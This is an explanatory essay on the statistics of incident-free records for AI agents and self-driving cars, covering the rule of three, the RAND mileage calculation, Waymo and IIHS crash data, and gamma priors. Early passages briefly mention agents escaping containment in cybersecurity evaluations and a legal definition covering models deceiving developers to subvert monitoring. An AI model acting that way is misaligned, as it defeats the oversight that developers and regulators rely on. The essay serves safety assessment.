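# How long an AI system must run without serious incidents to show that its incident rate is below a target

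## What an incident-free record is meant to show

An incident-free record is a period of operation in which a system could have caused serious harm and nobody recorded that it did. Developers and authorities can use such records as evidence that serious harm is rare. How much a record proves depends largely on its length, and the statistics for working this out are old. Surgeons apply them to complications they have not yet seen, and nuclear engineers apply them to failures at power plants. For AI systems, the question is likewise how long a deployed system must run without a serious incident before anyone can say that its incident rate is below a stated limit.

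The question is pressing because of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks through software tools with little human checking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or used whatever network access they had, and affected real systems. A deployment record could show how often agents do such things in normal service, which these evaluations don't show because ordinary safeguards were weakened or off.

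A developer might require a period without serious incidents before widening a release, say from fifty customers to five thousand. An auditor might check whether the developer's record supports the rate it advertises, and a regulator might specify the required incident-free period in an approval before the system goes live. Insurers might use the record to price risk, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes among the uses of incident reports.

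### What counts as an incident

A serious incident here means an event that meets a severity definition the assessor fixed before observation started. Several laws offer such definitions, and the same event can count as serious under one but not another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable general-purpose models, defines a "critical safety incident". That term includes cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, and the deception materially raises catastrophic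 risk, even if nobody is hurt.

So an agent that fooled its monitors for a week but did no damage could break an incident-free record in California but not in the EU. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, but an earlier version counted only events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage. A system could run for decades without an event of that size and still harm individual people during that time.

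Wei and Heim count both near misses and actual harm as incidents. A record free of both supports a stronger claim than a record free of harm alone, and it is harder to achieve.

The definition of an incident also needs a rule for counting repeated failures. Suppose a faulty tool update leads forty agents to delete customers' files within an hour. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. A record with no incidents has a count of zero under either rule, but the rule changes what that record means. If the forty deletions count as one incident, a low incident rate doesn't limit how many customers each incident affects.

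### Exposure, and the unit that measures it

Exposure is the amount of operation in which an incident could occur. The *Glossary* from Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, requires a stated unit for exposure, such as reactor-critical-years or site-calendar-hours. The choice of unit affects how much exposure is counted, because a reactor shut down for maintenance adds calendar hours but no critical years.

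The incident rate, λ, is the expected number of serious incidents per unit of exposure. The target rate, λ0, is the rate that λ must be shown to be below. The observation window, T, is the exposure over which incidents are counted for the claim, and a clean window is one with no recorded incidents.

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A company runs an agent service that logs 10,000 agent-hours a day, equivalent to roughly 417 agents running around the clock. One agent-hour is one agent able to act for one hour. The target is one serious incident per million agent-hours, so λ0 = 0.000001 per agent-hour. At exactly that rate, the service would have an incident every 100 days on average, or 0.3 incidents in a 30-day month.

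If the business grows to 100,000 agent-hours a day while the incident rate per agent-hour stays the same, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.3 to 3 a month. A regulator who cares about the people affected by those incidents may therefore want a limit per calendar month. To stay within a limit of 0.3 a month, the company would have to cut its hourly rate tenfold.

Stating the target per task changes the claim again. If a task takes half an hour on average, one incident per million hours amounts to one per two million tasks. If customers then start to hand over two-hour tasks, the same hourly rate becomes one incident per 500,000 tasks, four times as high, although the agents behave no differently from hour to hour. Counting idle time can make the incident rate look lower. If the company also logged the hours agents spend waiting for a person's approval, and those made up 40% of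 the total, "one per million logged hours" would be one per 600,000 hours in which an agent could do anything.

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) works through the same difficulty for hospitals. One could divide the harms by every output a model generates, every clinical decision it informed, or every patient encounter in which it was active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. At 300 per stay, one harm in 10,000 stays is also one harm in three million outputs, which gives a vendor a reason to report the second figure. Santoro considers self-driving cars the easy case because miles are simple to define and companies already record them. Pan and colleagues list task-hours and tool calls among the candidates for agents. No unit is right for every purpose, but the target and the record have to use the same unit, and a sensible choice is one along which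 the risk plausibly accumulates.

### Why zero incidents is not a zero rate

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) addressed surgeons who claimed series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. If an operation carries a risk p of such an event, the chance that n independent patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 in 100 and 50 patients, that chance is about 60%. More than half of surgeons operating at that risk would therefore have a spotless record after 50 patients, even though their operations were no safer than the others'.

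Eypasch then applied the calculation to published series of laparoscopic appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The 95% upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 procedures for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest. The smallest series therefore could not exclude a risk of nearly 12 in 100, which would be appalling for such a serious injury.

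The same reasoning works on hours. Cut the window T into n tiny slices. The chance of an incident in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance that every slice passes without one is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink, this tends to

P(no incident in T) = exp(−λT)

Only the product λT matters, which is the number of incidents one would expect in the window. For the invented service the formula gives:

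| True rate, per million agent-hours | Chance of a clean 30 days (300,000 agent-hours) | Chance of a clean 100 days (1,000,000 agent-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 (the target) | 74% | 37% |
| 2 | 55% | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5% | under 0.01% |

A service with an incident rate five times the target has a better than one-in-five chance of running for thirty days without an incident. The company could truthfully announce such a month, but an auditor would learn little from it about whether the service meets the target. A hundred days without an incident would be much stronger evidence against rates far above the target, though a service exactly at the target would fail to achieve this 63% of the time.

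Counting tasks instead of hours changes the method slightly. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to judging suspected side effects of drugs, recommends a binomial calculation when the denominator is a number of patients and a Poisson calculation when it is patient-years. Tasks correspond to patients, and agent-hours to patient-years. The two calculations give nearly the same result for risks this small. For example, 600,000 half-hour tasks, each with a one-in-two-million risk of an incident, also have a 74% chance of passing without one.

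### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula comes from the Poisson process, a model in which incidents occur independently at a constant rate λ. The number of incidents in a window of length T then has a Poisson distribution with mean λT, so the probability of no incidents is exp(−λT). Applying the model to a real log requires four assumptions, two about the system and two about the people who keep the log.

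The incident rate must stay constant throughout the observation window and for as long afterwards as anyone relies on the claim. Agent services rarely go that long without changes. Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change of prompt, model, tool or workflow and to retest the affected parts, since evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer be valid.

Incidents must also be independent, meaning that they do not arrive in batches and that neither an incident nor a long quiet spell changes the chance of the next one. This assumption fits poorly when four hundred agents run on one model and read the same poisoned web page. Road data offer a practical check on the first two assumptions. Pan and colleagues fitted a Poisson model, with a trend over time for each company, to 479 disengagements that four self-driving car developers reported in California between December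 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash. For Cruise and Zoox, the monthly counts varied about as much as the model predicts. For Waymo the variance was about twice the Poisson value, and for Pony AI about three times. Dependence between events could explain the excess, but so could changes in the rate that the fitted trend missed, and we cannot tell which from the variance alone.

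The log has to include every serious incident. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, any report of zero events raises two questions: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers follow, for how long? The formula deals only with the second. Sidhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents at generative AI cloud services. A log based only on monitors could have missed more than a third of those incidents. Drug-safety assessors sometimes allow for under-reporting by multiplying the observed cases by as much as ten, but this cannot correct a record of zero incidents, because the result is still zero.

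Finally, the definition of a serious incident must stay fixed. If the company can look at a deleted database, find that the customer had a backup, and only then decide that the event was not serious, it can keep almost any record clean. The probability in the formula is meaningful only for a class of events specified in advance.

### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

Even if all four assumptions hold, an incident-free period gives only an upper limit on the incident rate. Statisticians use two kinds of upper limit, which people often confuse.

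A confidence bound is an upper limit computed by a method that would cover the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, such as 95%. The last row of the table shows that at 10 incidents per million agent-hours, a clean 30 days has a probability of 5%. Higher rates make a clean 30 days even less likely, so the 95% confidence bound after one is about 10 per million, ten times the target. The 95% describes how often the method covers the true rate over many uses. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not, as Idaho National Laboratory notes in its definition of confidence intervals.

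A credible bound is an upper limit that the incident rate falls below with a stated probability, given the data and a prior. The prior is a distribution that describes what the assessor believed about the rate before seeing the data. Most people want a statement of this kind, and most wrongly interpret a confidence bound as one.

The method's overall failure rate can be much lower than its failure rate among clean records. In another invented example, 1,000 agent services each run for 300,000 agent-hours. Of these, 900 have a true rate of 12 incidents per million agent-hours and 100 have a true rate of 1. About 25 of the bad services and 74 of the good ones will have no incidents, and all 99 will get the same 95% upper confidence bound of 10 per million. That bound is wrong for the 25 bad services. The method fails for only 2.5% of the 1,000 services, well within its 5% allowance, but all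 the failures are services with clean records. An assessor who knew the mix of services and saw one clean record should put the probability that the service's true rate exceeds the bound at about 25%.

With a better mix of services, the error would be in the opposite direction, and the assessor could be much more than 95% sure. The confidence bound is 10 per million in both cases because its calculation doesn't include the mix. A credible bound does include it, so somebody has to state and defend a prior. For a new kind of agent with few comparable services, the prior can be the most disputed part of the assessment.

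## How long the record must be when no incident occurs

An assessor can compute a confidence bound without a prior, using only the observation window, the number of incidents and a confidence level. When there are no incidents, the assessor can find the required length of the window with one line of algebra.

Take a service whose incident rate is exactly the target, λ0. Its chance of getting through a window of length T without an incident is exp(−λ0T), and any worse service has a smaller chance. Suppose the assessor wants no service at or above the target to have more than a 5% chance of passing. The shortest window that achieves this satisfies

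exp(−λ0T) = 0.05

so λ0T = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and T ≈ 3.0/λ0. The window has to be long enough for a service at the target rate to have three incidents on average. With a target of one incident per million agent-hours, the example company needs 3.0 million clean agent-hours. At 10,000 agent-hours a day, that takes 300 days.

The same equation, solved for the rate, is known as the rule of three. After a time T without an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 3/T. After n tasks or operations without one, it is 3/n. When n is small, the rule gives a slightly higher, and so more cautious, bound than the exact binomial calculation. For 50 operations without a death, the bound is 6% by the rule and 5.8% by the exact calculation. For 10 operations, the bounds are 30% and 26%.

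Other confidence levels only change the multiplier, which is −ln(1 − confidence level):

| Confidence level | Multiplier | Clean agent-hours needed | Days at 10,000 agent-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 million | 69 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.30 million | 230 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 3.00 million | 300 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.61 million | 461 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds about five months. Lowering the target adds far more, because the time required is inversely proportional to the target. At 95% confidence, a target of one incident per ten million agent-hours would take 3,000 days, or over eight years. A larger service needs less time. At 100,000 agent-hours a day, the original target requires only 30 days, though a month leaves little time for slow changes in the incident rate to show up.

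A plan that requires zero incidents fails if one occurs, even on day 299. An assessor can instead allow for incidents, but the multiplier then rises from 3.0 to 4.7 for one incident and 6.3 for two.

### What the 95% covers

One in twenty services running exactly at the target rate would get through the 300 days without an incident, and so would about one in 400 of those running at twice that rate. As with the 1,000 services in the earlier example, the assessor can't work out from the 95% alone what share of the services that pass are bad.

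The bound is the highest incident rate that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence, not an estimate of the true rate. A record of 300 days without an incident is compatible with a rate just under one per million hours and also with a rate a hundred times lower. A company that advertises "one incident per million hours, with 95% confidence" after such a record has mistaken the bound for a measured rate. If the true rate were equal to the bound, the next 300 days would bring three incidents on average.

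The assessor also has to set the start date of the window in advance. If the company may start counting after its latest incident, it can pass by waiting for a long gap that occurs by chance. A service whose incident rate stays exactly at the target would complete its first 300-day stretch without an incident after about 1,900 days on average.

Assessing a clean record before the window ends is less harmful, provided the assessor reports the lower confidence. After 100 days without a serious incident, the example company can claim with 63% confidence that its rate is below the target. After 200 days, it can claim this with 86% confidence.

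### The RAND calculation

The best-known use of this bound concerns self-driving cars. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths). At the time, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

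Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial that the car either survives or fails. If R is the probability of no failure in a mile, the confidence C after n failure-free miles is

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

With R = 99.9999989% and C = 95%, n is 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

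The required distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. By the same formula, the required distance would fall to 64 million miles at 50% confidence and rise to over 420 million at 99%.

Showing that the rate is below a target takes much less driving for milder events, which are more common. Reported injuries occurred at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough, which the same fleet would drive in about two months. Reported crashes occurred at 190 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 1.6 million crash-free miles.

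All these distances assume that no incidents occur. Kalra and Paddock expected self-driving cars to kill people sometimes, so they also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate within 20%. When a count x follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√x times the estimate on either side. Setting 1.96/√x to 0.2 gives x = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the 100-car fleet about 400 years.

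A third calculation concerned fleets that are better than human drivers, but not perfect. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the improvement were only 5%, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

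### Objections to the RAND conclusion

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need evidence besides test mileage. A reader can accept their arithmetic and still question how widely that conclusion applies.

Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet covers about 22 million miles a year. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, gives the total for Waymo's robotaxis as 170 million miles in December 2025. Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026, an increase of roughly 17 million a month, so 275 million miles now looks feasible. But these cars carry paying passengers on public roads, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before release. A large fleet gathers the miles faster only by exposing the public to a death rate that is not yet known. Kalra and Paddock had suggested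 pilot deployments as a step before widespread use, with liability shared between developers, insurers, government and consumers.

The billions of miles also depend on the assumed improvement of 20%. Waymo notes on its safety hub, where it publishes its miles and crashes, that larger differences take fewer miles to detect. By an exact Poisson calculation, a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would need to drive about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, and it would have an 87% chance of doing so. This is a strong objection to quoting 11 billion miles as the requirement for every comparison with human drivers. It doesn't change the minimum of 275 million miles, which applies to any fleet, however safe.

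Evaluators can also count milder crashes, which are common enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles can provide some evidence about crash and injury rates. Estimating the death rate from that evidence requires assuming that the ratio of fatal to minor crashes is about the same for the new system as for human drivers. This assumption could fail if the system avoids most minor crashes but handles one rare, deadly situation badly.

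Simulation can also provide evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided every one when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such results may well justify a claim with fewer miles, but the claim then depends on how faithful the simulation is, which must be defended separately. I think the RAND result is best read as showing what can be proved from mileage alone. Each way of reducing the miles needed adds an assumption that can't be checked from the mileage itself.

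The calculation set the required distance too low by treating the human death rate as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and if it keeps falling, the required distance will keep growing. Random error in the human rate matters much less. In a worked example on Waymo's hub, the interval hardly changes once the human comparison group has driven more than 100 million miles. Unreported crashes are a bigger problem, because more human miles don't correct for them.

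### Three areas with no serious crash

Waymo's hub covers rider-only miles, the company's term for miles with no human driver in the car, in five areas. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates on the same kinds of streets, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. One measure counts crashes in which somebody was seriously injured or killed, according to the police report. At human rates, 271.3 million miles should have produced about 58 such crashes. The published percentages imply that Waymo had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

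Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had none, which lets us apply the bound three times:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 2.8% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |

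On the hub, all three areas show a 100% reduction against human drivers. The Los Angeles record rules out a crash rate anywhere near the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record, so the 100% figure is weak evidence that the fleet is safer than they are. Atlanta needs about 13.6 million miles without a crash before the upper bound on its crash rate falls to the human rate.

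Austin passes narrowly, and only with the one-sided bound used in the table, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the multiplier to −ln 0.025 = 3.69 and Austin's upper limit to about 0.18, just above the human rate of 0.17. The two-sided interval is arguably stricter than it needs to be, since the lower end is zero anyway when no incident has occurred. But the choice determines whether Austin passes, so an assessor has to make it before seeing the data.

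These three areas are in the table because their count was zero, and each of the five areas had a chance of reaching zero by luck. A simple correction is to test each area at 99% confidence instead of 95%. Los Angeles still passes easily, with a bound of 0.07, but Austin fails because its bound rises to 0.22.

Austin will probably have enough miles for a clear result soon. An earlier edition of Waymo's hub showed 10.7 million miles in the city at the end of 2025, which would have put the bound at 0.28 even with no serious crash. Six months later the mileage had doubled, which halved the bound. At that pace, Austin needed less than two more weeks without a serious crash to pass the two-sided test as well.

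A clean record can end just as quickly. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo vehicle. *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an online case entry in The Machine Record, draws on Waymo's report to the federal road safety regulator, which lists the pedestrian's injury as serious. The hub classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so if the police report agrees, Los Angeles will no longer have a count of zero serious crashes. The hub's conclusion would still hold, because one serious crash in 67.1 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.07 per million miles, less than half the human rate.

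Atlanta has a smaller margin. In October 2026, a speeding car hit an SUV there and then a stationary Waymo, and two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If that crash counts as an incident, Atlanta will need about 21.6 million miles instead of 13.6 million.

Waymo did little to cause either of these crashes, which is typical. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The hub counts crashes regardless of fault, so its rates depend partly on how other people drive, but the comparison is fair because the human rates do too.

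The hub leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human crashes also omit untouched vehicles. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways took a wrong route onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a live lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The hub's rule excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, although its stop plainly contributed.

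A clean record on city streets, however long, cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safe on freeways, and the hub's human benchmarks cover only surface streets. California has since banned the company's taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, as CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reported, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere.

### The insurance institute's check

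Waymo chose the methods behind its hub, so it matters whether outsiders reach similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers between 2021 and 2024.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, while people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers merged 1,692 federal records into 977 separate incidents, then dropped those that weren't crashes and those that happened off public roads or while a human was driving. That left 736 with a usable description. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

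Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The interval's width is close to what Kalra and Paddock's formula gives, which is about 25% (1.96/√64) on either side of the estimate.

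The results differed a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in little more than half a million miles, too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse there. A Poisson interval for the true rate would run from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

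The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. Waymo's hub shows 90% fewer injury crashes there, on a different measure and over a longer period. Part of the gap may arise because the IIHS researchers used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts for its cars driving mostly in the denser and more dangerous parts. If so, the study's 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage. The study has no human mileage broken down by speed limit or time of day, so it can't confirm this.

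The study is only a partly independent check on Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions, and the descriptions are often vague or partly redacted. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, though their judgements fit the records of police involvement. Federal records mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they rated as reportable and 16% of those they rated as not reportable.

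Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, but 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. No other company publishes the mileage needed for such a comparison. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

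No driverless Waymo was involved in a fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

### Deaths, and the 275 million miles

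Waymo's 271.3 million miles are within 2% of the distance in the RAND calculation. They come close to proving that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do only if nobody died in that distance.

By late August 2026, Waymos had been in three fatal collisions, and Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle (Understanding AI, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*).

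The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that an SUV hit a man in the road and he fell into the path of a Waymo, which the company says had slowed to about 5 mph. The 271.3 million miles don't cover this crash, because Dallas isn't among the hub's five areas and the hub's data end in June. Those miles therefore include two fatal crashes.

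With two events, the multiplier is 6.3 and the 95% upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice RAND's benchmark of 1.09. To lower the bound to 1.09, Waymo would need a total of about 580 million miles with no third fatal crash.

Excluding the two crashes because other people caused them would require changing the benchmark in the same way, since its 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles include deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong. If that change halved the benchmark, the required distance without a death would double to 550 million miles.

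The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because RAND's rate counts deaths, while the Waymo figure counts Waymo vehicles in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, the first method records one death and the second can record two vehicles. AGI Friday's blog post *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* describes one remedy that ignores fault and divides each death equally among the vehicles involved. This gives a fairer average, but it produces fractions of a death, and the Poisson bound works only with whole events.

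The human rate in the IIHS study, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, is a better match because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes and leaves out freeways. At that rate, human drivers would be in six fatal crashes on average over 271.3 million miles, and in two or fewer about 6% of the time, so Waymo falls just short of the 95% standard. The human figure covers earlier years and a different mix of cities, and a small correction for this could change whether Waymo passes. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it publishes none. If the human rate of 2.2 is right, Waymo would pass at about 285 million miles with no further fatal crash, or at about 350 million with one more.

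## Adding earlier beliefs with a gamma prior

The windows worked out so far use only the exposure and incident counts in the record. An assessor usually knows more, such as how the system did in the developer's pre-release tests, and similar services may already have long records. A credible bound can use this knowledge if the assessor first expresses it as a prior for the incident rate. When incidents follow a Poisson process, the usual choice is a gamma distribution because it keeps the arithmetic simple.

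### How the update works

A gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape a and an exposure b. Its density at an incident rate λ is

f(λ) = [b^a / Γ(a)] × λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

The term in square brackets doesn't contain λ and only makes the total probability equal one. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The distribution's mean is a/b and its variance is a/b².

Suppose the assessor then observes n incidents in an exposure T. For a given λ, the Poisson probability of that count is (λT)ⁿ exp(−λT)/n!. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this probability and rescales the result. Keeping only the factors that contain λ gives

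λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ) × λ^n exp(−λT) = λ^(a+n−1) exp(−(b+T)λ)

This is again a gamma distribution, with shape a + n and exposure b + T. If the assessor of the example service starts with a = 1 and b = 1 million agent-hours, the mean rate is one incident per million agent-hours. A hundred days without an incident add 1 million agent-hours to b and leave a unchanged, so the mean halves. An incident on the next day would raise a to 2 and bring the mean back to about one per million agent-hours.

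*A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure* (Waller and Martz, 1977) interprets the prior as an imaginary earlier test with *a* failures in *b* hours. So *b* is exposure that the assessor credits to the system before the window opens.

The shape a also determines how the prior distributes probability between low and high rates. If a is below 1, the density is highest at zero and has a long tail of high rates. If a is 1, the density falls exponentially from zero. If a is above 1, the density peaks at (a − 1)/b, and rates near zero become improbable. For a fixed mean, a small a suits an assessor who thinks the rate may be very low or very high, while a large a suits one who is fairly sure the rate is close to the mean.

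### From the prior to the window

After a clean window, the rate has a gamma distribution with shape a and exposure b + T. Multiplying the rate by b + T turns this into a gamma distribution with shape a and an exposure of 1, which no longer depends on the window. Call its 95% point g. The 95% credible bound on the rate is then g/(b + T), and setting the bound equal to the target gives the planning formula:

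T = g/λ0 − b

At 95%, g is 1.92 for a = 0.5, 3.00 for a = 1 and 4.74 for a = 2. Every credited hour removes one hour from the window. If the formula gives a negative number, the prior alone already puts a 95% probability on the rate being below the target. Waller and Martz accept this as a demonstration that needs no further testing. For a new AI service, a negative window is a good reason to re-examine the prior.

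With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives a window of 3.00/λ0, or 300 days, the same as the confidence calculation. The two methods also agree when incidents occur.

So the common misreading of a 95% confidence bound as a 95% probability corresponds to a prior with the same density at every rate from zero upwards. Under that prior, a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 incidents per million hours is just as likely as a rate between zero and one, which hardly anyone believes about a service that is ready for release.

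### Default priors

An assessor with little earlier evidence may want a prior that favours no particular rate. A density that is flat in the rate λ doesn't stay flat if the assessor works with the average time between incidents instead. The Jeffreys prior avoids this dependence on the assessor's choice of scale by always being flat in √λ. The random error of a Poisson count grows with its mean, but the square root of the count has roughly the same error whatever the mean, so a prior flat in √λ treats all rates alike relative to how well the data can distinguish them. Its density in λ is proportional to 1/√λ, which corresponds to a = 0.5 and b = 0. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes it as equivalent to half an event in zero observation time.

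The Jeffreys prior shortens the window to 1.92/λ0, or 192 days. A service running exactly at the target rate would have no serious incidents in that window 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the 300-day window.

Another candidate is a density proportional to 1/λ, with a = 0 and b = 0. After a clean record it gives no usable answer, because the resulting density has an infinite integral near a rate of zero. An assessor who asks for a neutral prior can thus get 300 days, 192 days or no answer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback make this complaint about records with no events in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They argue for priors that contain real information, and warn that combining default priors with 95% upper bounds to be conservative may backfire.

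Suppose the assessor of the example service divides serious incidents into ten categories, such as deleted data and leaked credentials, and gives each category its own Jeffreys prior. The total rate is the sum of ten independent rates, so its prior has a = 5 instead of 0.5, and g rises to 9.15. The required window grows from 192 to 915 days, although neither the service nor its record has changed. If the service would replace something more dangerous, waiting the extra two years is not cautious, because the more dangerous option stays in use during that time.

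Atwood himself objects that default priors can be unrealistic when data are sparse. His example is an emergency cooling system at boiling water reactors, which can fail because it is out of service for testing or maintenance when needed. That happened once in 63 demands between 1987 and 1993. There were two demands in 1993, and the system was in service for both. The Jeffreys prior for a probability in effect adds half a failure and one demand to the data, so an analyst with only the 1993 data would estimate a 17% chance (0.5/3) of finding the system out of service. With the data from all seven years, the estimate is about 2%.

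Atwood's remedy is to fix the prior mean at a value the analyst can defend and otherwise keep the prior as flat as possible on the Jeffreys scale. For an incident rate, this gives a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b set to match that mean. If the mean is the target λ0, b is 1/(2λ0), which is 500,000 agent-hours in the example, and the window shortens by the same amount, to 1.42 million agent-hours.

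### Three priors with the same mean

Atwood's prior is only one of many with a mean equal to the target. This table compares it with two others for the example service:

| Prior | Probability that the rate is under a tenth of the target | Probability that it is over three times the target | Clean agent-hours needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 million | 25% | 8% | 1.42 million | 142 |
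| a = 1, b = 1 million | 10% | 5% | 2.00 million | 200 |
| a = 2, b = 2 million | 2% | 2% | 2.74 million | 274 |

The assessor with a = 0.5 gives the most probability to a very high incident rate but needs the shortest window. The assessor with a = 2 needs a window almost twice as long, despite crediting the service with four times as much earlier exposure.

This is because a clean record helps exclude very high rates but does little to separate rates close to the target. A service at three times the target would have only a 1.4% chance of getting through 142 days without an incident, so a rate that high soon becomes improbable. A service 20% above the target would have an 18% chance, and one 20% below it a 32% chance. These chances are too close to distinguish the two rates well, and the assessor with a = 2 puts most of the prior weight near the target. After the same 142 clean days, the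 probability that the service meets the target is 95% for a = 0.5, 91% for a = 1 and 86% for a = 2.

Raising a and b together lengthens the window, because an assessor who starts out more certain that the rate is close to the target needs more evidence to conclude that it is lower. With a = 10 and b = 10 million, the prior mean still equals the target, and the window is 5.7 million hours. With a = 50 and b = 50 million, it is 12.2 million hours, or more than three years.

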